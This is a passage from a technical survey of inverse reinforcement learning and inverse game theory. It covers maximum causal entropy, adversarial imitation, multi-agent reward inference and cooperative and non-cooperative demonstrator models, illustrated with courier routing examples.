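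If V(s) were the largest Q(s, a), these equations would describe an optimal agent. In the shortcut example, the formula averages over the outcomes before comparing the roads, and the predicted probability falls to 27%. The gradient is still the expert's feature totals minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer show that with enough traces, the method amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the reward.

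Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the average of −log π(a | s). An adversary, much like the one in Syed and Schapire's game, sets the worst case by choosing any behaviour with the observed feature totals. This guarantee protects against inferring more from the traces than they support, but not against choosing the wrong features.

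A learner that models a demonstrator's mistakes accurately can avoid repeating some of them. In a simulated test, Ziebart and colleagues recorded five imperfect attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 steps long. The earlier margin-based method performed poorly because no cost function made these attempts optimal. Ziebart's method inferred a cost function whose best controller hovered better than the demonstrations. For quadratic costs, as in this task, the theory guarantees that such a controller will be at least as good as the demonstrator.

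### From a reward to a discriminator

Maximum entropy methods still have to plan again each time they adjust the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a researcher who only wants a good policy should infer a reward at all. Their answer uses the occupancy measure ρ(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. A policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, and no two policies have the same occupancy measure. Matching the expert's occupancy measure is the same as matching the expert's feature expectations when every state–action pair has its own feature.

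Write ρ_π for the learner's occupancy measure, ρ_E for the expert's and H(π) for the causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy inference looks for the reward under which the best policy beats the expert by as little as possible:

minimum over R of the maximum over π of [H(π) + sum of R(s, a) × (ρ_π(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a))]

If the reward can be any function at all, the result follows in three steps:

1. The expression describes a game in which one player chooses R to make the total small and the other chooses π to make it large. A minimax theorem allows the players to move in either order, so let the policy player go first.
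2. If the learner takes some action more often than the expert, the reward player can make that action's reward hugely negative and push the total down without limit. If the learner takes it less often, a hugely positive reward does the same. The policy player can prevent this only by matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly.
3. The entropy term ensures that the inferred reward has only one best policy. Planning with that reward therefore returns the policy from step 2.

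So inferring a reward and then optimising it together with an entropy term gives the same policy as matching the expert's distribution over states and actions. The learner can therefore try to match that distribution directly.

With limited data, an exact match is a bad goal. Most state–action pairs never appear in the traces, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon therefore add a penalty on the reward and show that each choice of penalty corresponds to a different way of measuring the distance between the two distributions. Allowing only weighted sums of features leads back to Abbeel and Ng's method or to Syed and Schapire's, depending on the limits on the weights. Those methods can't detect differences that the features leave out. Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows almost any reward, and the distance becomes a measure of how well a classifier can tell the learner's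 behaviour from the expert's:

maximum over D of [average of log D(s, a) for the learner + average of log(1 − D(s, a)) for the expert]

The discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. The best possible discriminator is ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E), and the learner receives a reward of −log D. If the learner takes an action three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the expert takes it three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39, which encourages the learner to take it more often.

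Both the policy and the discriminator are neural networks, and training alternates between them:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it separates these pairs from the expert's more accurately.
3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy slightly towards higher values of −log D, with a limit on how far it can change at once.
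4. Repeat.

The algorithm never solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward. It needs an environment to train in, but no hand-designed features or formula for the dynamics.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon compared this method with cloning and with two feature-based methods on nine simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. The experts were policies trained on each task's true reward. The table shows average scores on that reward for some of the tasks, where higher is better.

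| Task | Traces | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 1 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant (four legs) | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
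| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 11 | −6.2 | −6.1 | −4.1 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

Adversarial imitation matched the expert on several tasks with very few traces. Cloning needed many more and never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance on the humanoid, though with 25 traces it had almost caught up on the hopper. On the robot arm, cloning was clearly better with 4 traces, when the adversarial learner scored below a random policy (−43.2). The two were level with 11 traces, and cloning was ahead again with 18, although an entropy bonus raised the adversarial method's score to −5.0.

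The experiment favoured the adversarial method in several ways. For the humanoid, the method practised on 75 million state–action pairs, while cloning used no practice. Ho and Ermon report that their method needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn from the true reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contrasts this with DAgger, which needs an expert on call but much less trial and error. The amount of trial and error the adversarial method needs could be dangerous on a physical robot.

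The reward −log D is also always positive, and in the walking tasks a run ends when the body falls over. The learner therefore earns more reward by staying upright, even if the discriminator is uninformative, whereas behaviour cloning has no such incentive.

Another objection is that each demonstration trace contained only about 50 state–action pairs, although an expert run on the pole-balancing task lasts 200 steps. Thinning out the traces handicaps cloning in particular, because it learns only from the recorded pairs, while the adversarial learner can fill in the gaps by practising. A company with complete recordings would have several times as many examples per run, and the experiment doesn't show how well cloning would do with them.

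The cloning scores were erratic as well. On a two-legged walking task, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 traces but only 1,264 with 18. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs on the four simplest tasks but apparently used a single run per setting on the others, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the humanoid results, which are too far apart. Adversarial training also has problems with stability, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe a series of later methods intended to fix them.

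### A reward that disappears

The discriminator serves as a reward during training, but it doesn't describe what the expert wants. Its output depends on how the current learner differs from the expert, so it changes whenever the learner does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, points out that if training succeeds completely, the discriminator always outputs 0.5. The reward −log D is then 0.69 for every action in every state. Ng and Russell had to exclude this kind of useless constant reward in 2000.

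For a courier, adversarial imitation produces a policy that drives like the expert on the current map. If a bridge closes, a planner can reuse v, but it can't use a discriminator that rates all streets equally. The policy would need more training, and the discriminator would compare the policy's detours with traces recorded when the bridge was open. From 2017, researchers modified the discriminator to try to extract a reward that still works after such changes.

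## 2010 to 2026: agents who respond to one another

The methods described so far treat everything around the agent as fixed dynamics. That suits a bridge or a road surface, but other drivers also plan, and their choices affect the travel time on each road. Game-theoretic modelling covers this case. The modeller assumes the players' payoffs and picks a solution concept, a rule for deciding which combinations of strategies are plausible, then computes the strategies that satisfy the rule and uses them as the prediction.

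### Two couriers and two roads

Suppose couriers A and B leave the same depot every morning and care only about driving time. The main road takes 12 minutes if only one of them uses it and 20 minutes if both do. The side road always takes 16 minutes.

| | B takes the main road | B takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the main road | A 20, B 20 | A 12, B 16 |
| A takes the side road | A 16, B 12 | A 16, B 16 |

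The most common solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The couriers have two equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomness). In each, one courier takes the main road and the other the side road, and either would lose 4 minutes by switching.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each courier chooses at random. If B takes the main road with probability p, A's expected time there is 12(1 − p) + 20p = 12 + 8p minutes. This equals 16 when p is one half, so A has no reason to prefer either road. The same is true for B, so each courier taking the main road half the time is an equilibrium.

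The payoffs are completely known here, but they allow three different predictions. In the two pure equilibria, the couriers never share a road and drive for a combined 28 minutes. In the mixed equilibrium, they meet on the main road on a quarter of mornings, and their combined driving time averages 32 minutes. Bergerson (2021), in the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lists the lack of a rule for choosing among equilibria as a practical limit of the Nash equilibrium, along with the assumption that players are always rational and know this about each other.

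A correlated equilibrium adds a mediator, such as a traffic light or a dispatcher, who draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The draw is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. A dispatcher could toss a coin each morning to decide who gets the main road, so that each courier averages 14 minutes. Many other draws also work, provided that neither way of sharing a road is more likely than either way of splitting up. The couriers could therefore meet on the main road on as many as a third of mornings. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, with independent recommendations.

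A quantal response equilibrium replaces perfect players with the noisily rational agents described earlier, each responding to how often the other takes each action. If B takes the main road with probability q, A takes it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(12 + 8q − 16)))

and B's formula is the same with the roles reversed. If the sensitivity β is 0.5 per minute or less, the only solution is for both to take the main road half the time. With β = 1, there are two more solutions, in which one courier takes the main road 98% of the time and the other 2%.

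Level-k models do not assume equilibrium. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. If level 0 takes whichever road is faster when empty, level 1 takes the side road and level 2 takes the main road. Two level-2 couriers would therefore meet on the main road every morning, which no Nash equilibrium predicts. Bergerson describes a method that infers players' depth of reasoning together with their rewards. Its developers tested it on simulated agents and recordings of drivers merging. The method assumes that each player's depth stays constant, although depth appeared to fluctuate in the recordings while drivers competed to go first.

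### A dislike that does not exist

Suppose the couriers have settled into the equilibrium in which A takes the main road and B the side road. A researcher has only B's traces and a map that gives the main road's time as 12 minutes. B appears to waste 4 minutes every morning by taking the side road, which takes 16. If d is B's dislike of the main road, measured in minutes, B's choice is optimal only if 16 ≤ 12 + d. The researcher concludes that d is at least 4, although B doesn't mind the main road.

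More data would not correct this. In the mixed equilibrium, B takes each road half the time, so a Boltzmann model assigns the two roads equal reward and gives d = 4 exactly, whatever the value of β. If A leaves the company, the inferred reward still makes the two roads equal for B, but the real B would switch to the main road and save 4 minutes.

With the correct figure of 20 minutes, the condition becomes 16 ≤ 20 + d, so d only has to be at least −4, which allows the true value of zero. The researcher can make this correction without knowing what A wants. If A takes the main road out of fixed habit, A's van has the same effect on B as roadworks that add 8 minutes. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) hold the other players' policies fixed and average the dynamics and rewards over those players' actions. This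 leaves an ordinary problem with one agent, which they call an induced Markov decision process.

This stops working when the other player replans. Suppose that the company pays B a bonus worth 5 minutes for using the main road. If A stays there, the main road counts as 20 − 5 = 15 minutes for B, so B switches to it. The single-agent model, which holds A's route fixed, predicts that both couriers will take 20 minutes. But A can now save 4 minutes by moving to the side road, so A takes 16 minutes and B takes 12. The model predicts B's choice correctly but gets both driving times wrong.

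When there are many drivers, one driver's change of route makes almost no difference to the others. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe this as the core assumption of mean-field games, in which each agent responds to the distribution of a whole population but can't influence it. Under this assumption, a researcher can treat traffic as fixed when predicting how one courier will respond to a private bonus, but not when predicting how drivers will respond to a toll that applies to everyone, because the toll will change the traffic.

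### Behaviour with no more regret

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell posed the inverse problem for single-round games in *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games* (2010). The researcher knows the players, their actions and the features of every outcome, such as minutes driven, but not the weights that turn features into payoffs. The goal is to predict the same players' future behaviour from recorded outcomes.

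In a game, a high payoff is a poor sign of good play because it also depends on the other players. The method therefore uses regret, the average amount a player would gain by switching to a different action whenever a mediator recommends a particular one. For every possible set of weights, the prediction must have no more regret than the recorded behaviour. This includes the true weights, so if the players were in a correlated equilibrium, the prediction is also a correlated equilibrium. Abbeel and Ng's argument had the same form but used value instead of regret.

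Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, showed how to check this condition for infinitely many weights at once:

1. For each possible switch of actions, list the average change in every feature, such as minutes and fuel saved. The regret of that switch is w · r, where r is this list.
2. Require each list for the predicted behaviour to be a weighted average of the lists for the recorded behaviour.
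3. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. For any w, the prediction's regret is therefore no larger than the largest regret in the record.

They proved that the converse also holds, so the requirement in step 2 doesn't exclude any distribution it should allow. Many distributions usually satisfy the requirement, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, as Ziebart's single-agent method did for routes.

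The 2010 experiment used Chicken, a game in which two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes straight while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and both get −10 if they crash. In the demonstrations, one player went straight 60% of the time while the other stopped, and they swapped roles the other 40%. The method predicted each of these outcomes a third of the time, both players stopping 30% of the time, and a crash 3.7% of the time, although the demonstrators never crashed. Waugh and colleagues call this prediction a correlated equilibrium, but the printed figures narrowly fail to meet the condition, because a player instructed to go straight can expect −0.1 for obeying and 0 for stopping. Low regret means that players have little reason to disobey, but it doesn't rule out outcomes that would matter a great deal to someone using the predictions.

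In 2011 they simulated seven drivers going home at rush hour, each with four possible routes, giving 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. The features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The simulated drivers cared mainly about time and slightly about fuel, and played an approximate correlated equilibrium. With only 16 observations, the regret method was already close to its best accuracy. A method that counted how often each combination occurred became more accurate than the regret method only after about 10,000 observations. With limited data, the regret method also predicted better than single-agent maximum entropy inference applied to each driver separately.

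They then changed the game and predicted behaviour in it without new data. The table shows the average of −log(predicted probability), where lower is better. The true distribution would score about 2.7, and treating every outcome as equally likely would score about 6.8.

| Change | Logistic regression on outcome features | Regret method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
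| Drivers care more about fuel | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Construction on the main road | 3.35 | 2.97 |

This is a direct test of transfer. Copying the joint distribution of routes could not be tested this way, because that distribution doesn't cover a new highway. But the comparison leaves out the single-agent method, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage in new games came from modelling the drivers' interaction. The simulation also satisfied the method's assumptions, with the right features and players close to equilibrium.

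The number of observations needed for a guarantee grows slowly with the number of players. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method estimates every regret to within ε, relative to the size of the payoffs, from

M ≥ (2/ε²) × log(2 × switches × features/δ)

observations. With seven drivers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,000, far fewer than the number of outcomes.

### Explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one

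Ten couriers with four routes each have more than a million combined choices, so a researcher can't list every payoff. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study games whose payoffs can be described compactly. On a road network, for example, a courier's delay on each road depends only on how many vans use it, so 120 numbers describe all the payoffs for 12 roads and up to 10 vans.

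They showed that for most of the compact games that researchers study, a linear program of manageable size finds payoffs that explain an observed equilibrium. Each inequality in it states that one player doesn't gain by replacing one action with another. In the two-courier example, let a be the main road's time for one van and b its time for two. If the researcher sees A on the main road and B on the side road every day, the inequalities are

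a ≤ 16 ≤ b

If each courier independently takes the main road half the time, the condition is a + b = 32. Records from days when some roads are closed add more inequalities for the same unknowns.

Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players, because the equilibrium conditions multiply unknown probabilities by one another and by payoffs. In the inverse problem the probabilities are known, so the conditions are linear in the payoffs. The problem is harder if the researcher doesn't know the structure of the game, such as which players affect one another. Kuleshov and Schrijvers proved that finding the structure and the payoffs together is NP-hard in general, which means no efficient solution is known.

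Their method needs the exact equilibrium probabilities and covers only games with one round. In 2024, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* extended efficient computation to Markov games, in which several players act repeatedly and their joint actions determine the next state. The algorithm, which never has to compute an equilibrium, has two opposing parts. One chooses payoffs that make the observed behaviour look stable, and the other finds the deviations that would gain the players most. If the first part sets the time for two vans on the main road at 14 minutes, the second finds that B could save 2 minutes by leaving the side road, so the first has to raise that time. For one-round games with suitable payoffs, the number of steps needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows with 1/ε².

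A version of the method uses recorded histories of play to search for payoffs together with an equilibrium that reproduces the records on average. On real data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices more accurately than ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. Better forecasts don't show that it found the traders' actual payoffs, however.

### One player at a time

Fu and colleagues avoid solving games by splitting the problem into single-agent ones:

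1. Estimate every player's policy from the traces, for example by behaviour cloning.
2. Pick one player and hold the others to their estimated policies.
3. Infer that player's reward with a single-agent method that matches the demonstrator's value, such as feature matching.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other players.

In any Markov game, the recorded behaviour is then an approximate equilibrium of the inferred rewards. A stronger guarantee holds in one-round games if the single-agent method matches each demonstrator's value to within ε and no demonstrator could have gained more than δ by deviating. When N learners each plan with their own inferred reward, none can gain more than 2Nε + δ by deviating, as measured by the true rewards. For two couriers in exact equilibrium (δ = 0) and ε = 0.25 minutes, this limit is 1 minute. The proof replaces the demonstrators with learners one at a time,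 and each replacement changes any player's payoff by at most ε.

That proof fails in most Markov games, because replacing one player changes the dynamics for the others. Cloning errors can also add up to 2r_max Nc/(1 − γ)² to the mismatch in value, where N is the number of players, c is the largest cloning error and r_max is the largest reward per step. With two players, a 1% error, γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, this bound is 400, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

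The method worked better in practice than this suggests. Fu and colleagues tested it on Keep-Away, a simulated game in which one agent tries to reach a target while another pushes it away. The most an agent could gain by deviating was 0.067 with their method, 0.033 with a multi-agent version of adversarial imitation and 0.032 with behaviour cloning, compared with 41.3 with random play. They treat the three methods as roughly equal. But the agent's return was −6.5 with their method and −3.9 with behaviour cloning, close to the expert's −3.8, so behaviour cloning, the simplest method, did at least as well in this game.

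Inferring a player's reward while holding the other players' behaviour fixed can also misrepresent the game. From demonstrations of Chicken in which the first player always swerved and the second always went straight, the method inferred that the first likes swerving and the second likes going straight, regardless of what the other does. These rewards reproduce the demonstrations perfectly but omit the conflict between the players. If the second player followed its inferred reward against a new opponent who always went straight, the two would crash.

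The researchers measured the effect of this kind of error in a simulated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. They inferred one bidder's reward from auctions against three rivals, then lowered the rivals' average valuations of the item by 1. One version of the method used a neural network that could learn almost any reward. The other had the auction's payoff rule built in and inferred only the bidder's average valuation.

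| Strategy | Payoff against the original rivals | Payoff against the new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Infer a neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Infer only the valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Equilibrium play with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |

The neural-network reward transferred no better than the copied bidding rule, while the single number almost matched the true reward. Inferring a reward helped here because the reward class was narrow enough for behaviour to identify the right member. A researcher has to get this restriction from somewhere other than the traces. Fu and colleagues suggest that watching the same player face many different opponents might be an alternative, but they did not test it.

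### More payoffs fit, and they matter more

Even with a single agent, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The ambiguity is greater in games, because each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions, while the player's behaviour reveals only how good each action is on average, given what the others usually do. If two players have three actions each, a player has nine unknown payoffs, but their behaviour provides only two independent action frequencies.

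The couriers' half-and-half behaviour is even consistent with a game that has the opposite incentives. The behaviour requires only that a + b = 32. The true values, 12 for one van and 20 for two, satisfy this, but so do 20 for one van and 12 for two, which would mean the couriers prefer to drive together. A dispatcher should send them down different roads in the true game, but down the same road in the other.

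*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) makes the same point with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or each settle for a hare. Seeing both hunt the stag shows only that neither would gain by switching to hares while the other kept hunting the stag. It does not constrain either player's payoffs when the other hunts hares.

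They also explain why ambiguity is a bigger problem in games. With one agent, all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value, so a learner can follow any of them. Different equilibria of one game can have different values, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with another player's strategy from a different one can be worse than either equilibrium. Even if two learners know the couriers' exact payoffs, one may plan for the equilibrium in which A gets the main road and the other for the one in which B does. Both vans could then end up on the main road for 20 minutes.

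For this reason, Freihaut and Ramponi replace the usual imitation gap with a Nash imitation gap, the most any player could gain under the true rewards by deviating from the learned strategies. The gap is zero exactly when the learned strategies are in equilibrium. It is 4 minutes when both vans take the main road.

Players who sometimes make mistakes can reduce the ambiguity. A perfectly rational player reveals only which action is best, but how often a player makes a mistake also reveals how much reward it loses. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) reports this advantage in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds. Its algorithm provably learns efficiently when the players are less than perfectly rational, while similar problems with perfectly rational players are statistically or computationally intractable.

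In Freihaut and Ramponi's numerical example of the stag hunt, both hunters have the same payoffs but different known sensitivities, and one hunts the stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. These figures imply that hunting the stag is better by about 3 if the other player also hunts it, and that hunting hares is better by about 1 otherwise. This recovers the structure of the game, but not the absolute level of the payoffs.

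They state that adding noise of this kind guarantees a single equilibrium. The two couriers' game is a counterexample, since it has three quantal response equilibria at β = 1. A single equilibrium is only guaranteed if the noise is large enough, so a researcher who assumes one has to check the noise level.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for determining payoffs uniquely in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes a known sensitivity and payoffs that are a weighted sum of d features. Taking logarithms of the action frequencies turns the quantal response formulas into m + n − 2 linear equations in the weights, where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. The weights are unique exactly when d of these equations are independent. If each player has three actions, there are four equations, so a researcher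 can recover at most four weights, while a full payoff table has nine entries. The researcher estimates the frequencies from the data and finds the weights by least squares.

Another approach is to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit and postpone choosing among them. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, proved that this can be impossible if the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium. Suppose A always takes the main road and B never does. B's payoff on the main road can then be anything up to B's payoff on the side road. If B takes the main road even once in a million mornings, B's payoffs on the two roads must be equal, because a rational player randomises only between equally good actions. The two sets of payoffs are very different, but a record of a few thousand mornings will almost certainly look the same in both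 cases.

One solution is to assume that players choose every action they use with at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1%, after about 300 observations there is only a 5% chance that a given action in use has not appeared. Alternatively, the researcher can look for all payoffs that make the behaviour an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than α by deviating. Small changes in the data then have less drastic effects, but a smaller α requires more observations.

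Making a prediction requires picking one set of payoffs. A second paper titled *Inverse Game Theory*, from 2025, chooses the incenter, a point well inside the set of payoffs that fit, because it is the most robust to the observed behaviour. Like Ng and Russell's margin, this is a sensible rule, but it isn't evidence about what the players want.

### Threats that never appear in the traces

Even if the aim is only to imitate, copying all the players accurately may not avoid these problems in a game with several rounds. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that in general Markov games, perfectly matching the experts' recorded behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learners are close to a Nash equilibrium.

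For example, suppose B stays off the main road because A would respond by taking B's best customers for the rest of the week. B never tests this, so the traces contain no retaliation. A clone of A can reproduce every recorded action and still do nothing when B moves to the main road. B would then gain by moving, so the copied strategies are not an equilibrium even though the originals were. Errors in states that nobody visits are harmless with one agent, but in a game another player may have a reason to visit those states.

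Cloning is safer when each expert has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that cloning can then produce a good approximate equilibrium. In other games, the learner may need to ask the experts questions. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) introduces two algorithms that reach an approximate Nash equilibrium this way, with a number of questions that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. DAgger also asks an expert, to correct a single learner's mistakes, but here the experts must also say how they would respond to moves their opponents have never made.

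## 2016 to 2026: demonstrators who know they are being watched

The methods so far assume that the demonstrator would have behaved the same way without an observer. That is fair for a taxi company's old GPS records. But a courier who is training a replacement may drive down an extra street to point out a hazard, and a courier who suspects that a rival is copying the route may take a detour. In both cases the demonstrator's best action depends on what the learner will infer from it, so the two are playing a game.

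### One reward, known to one player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a demonstrator who helps the robot learn. It identifies two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward and adopt it. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Second, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach the task, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are.

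Their game has these elements:

- states s, which both players can see
- one set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- dynamics T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depend on both players' actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive, where θ describes the person's preferences, like the courier's v
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
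- a discount factor γ

Only the person knows θ, and neither player needs a separate reward for teaching or learning.

Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here the only difference is that the person knows θ and the robot doesn't, so the game can be reduced to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person follows the rule, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update the probabilities of θ. The best policies therefore depend only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ.

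The simplified problem can still be very large. With 10 possible values of θ and 5 actions, the coordinator has almost 10 million rules to choose from at each step. The solution also assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Why an expert performance can be a poor lesson

Suppose a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

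An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever θ was below 0.5. The robot would see two staples, infer that θ lay between 0 and 0.5, plan with the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If θ is really 0.49, this misunderstanding reduces the reward.

| Person makes | Person's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
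| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains more than 4. Making staples is worth 92(1 − θ) in total and making one of each is worth 51, so the person should switch to one of each once θ reaches 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the person should keep making one of each until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.55. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. This shows that expert behaviour is sometimes not the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects an expert.

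For larger tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an approximate rule for choosing a teaching path τ:

maximise (reward along τ) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the path's feature totals, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ, and η sets the importance of teaching.

The experiment used a grid where a simulated person controlled the robot for the first half of the time. The robot inferred a reward with the maximum entropy method and then acted alone from a random starting point. In one example, the expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching path also visited a second good area. Over 500 random rewards, with 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward after teaching than after expert demonstrations, and made smaller errors in its predicted paths and inferred reward. All three differences were statistically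 very clear (F above 962), though F doesn't measure the size of the benefit. The teaching program also had an exact model of how the robot would learn, which few human teachers have.

### When the learner misreads a lesson

The robot in that experiment was being taught, but its inference didn't account for this. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should interpret a person's actions as deliberate hints. They call a person who simply does the task "literal" and one who is trying to teach "pedagogic".

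In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is literal puts the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person wasn't trying to teach.

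Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings have a fixed order in any game with a shared payoff, from best to worst:

1. a teacher with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

The first pairing is at least as good as the second because the robot's policy is the best reply to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because teaching a literal robot is no worse than ignoring it. The third is at least as good as the fourth because a literal robot's policy is the best reply to a literal person.

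They conclude that the literal robot is the more robust choice. But a designer chooses only the robot, and so should compare the losses from choosing the wrong one. That loss is the gap between pairings 1 and 2 if the person teaches, and the gap between pairings 3 and 4 if not. The proof doesn't show which gap is larger.

Data from 60 people are better evidence. The participants crossed grids with three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points scored by a learner who would see their demonstration. The literal robot inferred the reward more accurately than the pedagogic robot in both groups, although the difference was not statistically significant among the people who were trying to teach. One reason is that the pedagogic model described only 70% of these teachers better than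 the literal model did. This explains only part of the result, and giving the robot a model that better predicted the teachers' actions did not make its inferences more accurate.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, point out a weakness of literal robots. Walking on the pavement is a good choice whether or not grass is allowed. If the robot's initial probability that grass is forbidden is b, then seeing a perfectly rational person on the pavement raises it only to

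2b / (1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot still treats grass as probably allowed. The same formula applies to the block-building example, where one shape allows the next block to go on top or at the side and the other requires the side. If the robot strongly expects the first shape, it will still consider that shape more likely after the person places a block at the side, so the person can't stop it from finishing the wrong shape.

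Their robot assumes that the person has anticipated how a literal robot would respond, so it treats a block at the side as a signal for the second shape. They proved that one round of this reasoning is enough to produce an optimal pair of strategies in games where every goal can have its own distinguishing action. They argue that this robot gives people more control, even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to their actions.

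The two results concern different situations. Milli and Dragan's robot had to learn from a finished demonstration, where overconfidence can't be corrected, whereas a person building alongside a robot needs it to react to a single move. A literal reading is therefore the safer default for recorded demonstrations. Expecting hints makes more sense when the robot works with someone who knows how it will respond.

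### Demonstrators with something to hide

People often have only some goals in common. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, studied an informed player that chooses how clearly to show its aim. When two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles, the informed arm exaggerated its movement towards one handle, and the other arm learned the plan faster. In a furniture-moving task, an informed player that minimised only its own costs did not correct its partner's belief when the table was already near the desired angle. Li and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the informed player does better by influencing the others' beliefs than if they had known its aim from the start. Their method requires the informed player to know how the others update their beliefs.

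*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models two players whose interests conflict completely. An attacker on a computer network knows its target θ, and a defender doesn't. The game has the same elements as the cooperative one, except that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the defender knew how the attacker would behave for each possible target, it could use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about the target.

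But the attacker won't reveal its strategy, and may choose actions to make this calculation misleading. The defender therefore solves a different problem, called the dual game, in which the attacker can choose its own target and receives a bonus that depends on that choice. The defender looks for the strategy that minimises the attacker's best possible total. It keeps one number for each target instead of a belief, and updates these numbers using only the actions and states it observes. The resulting strategy is also an equilibrium strategy in the original game. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a series of linear programs.

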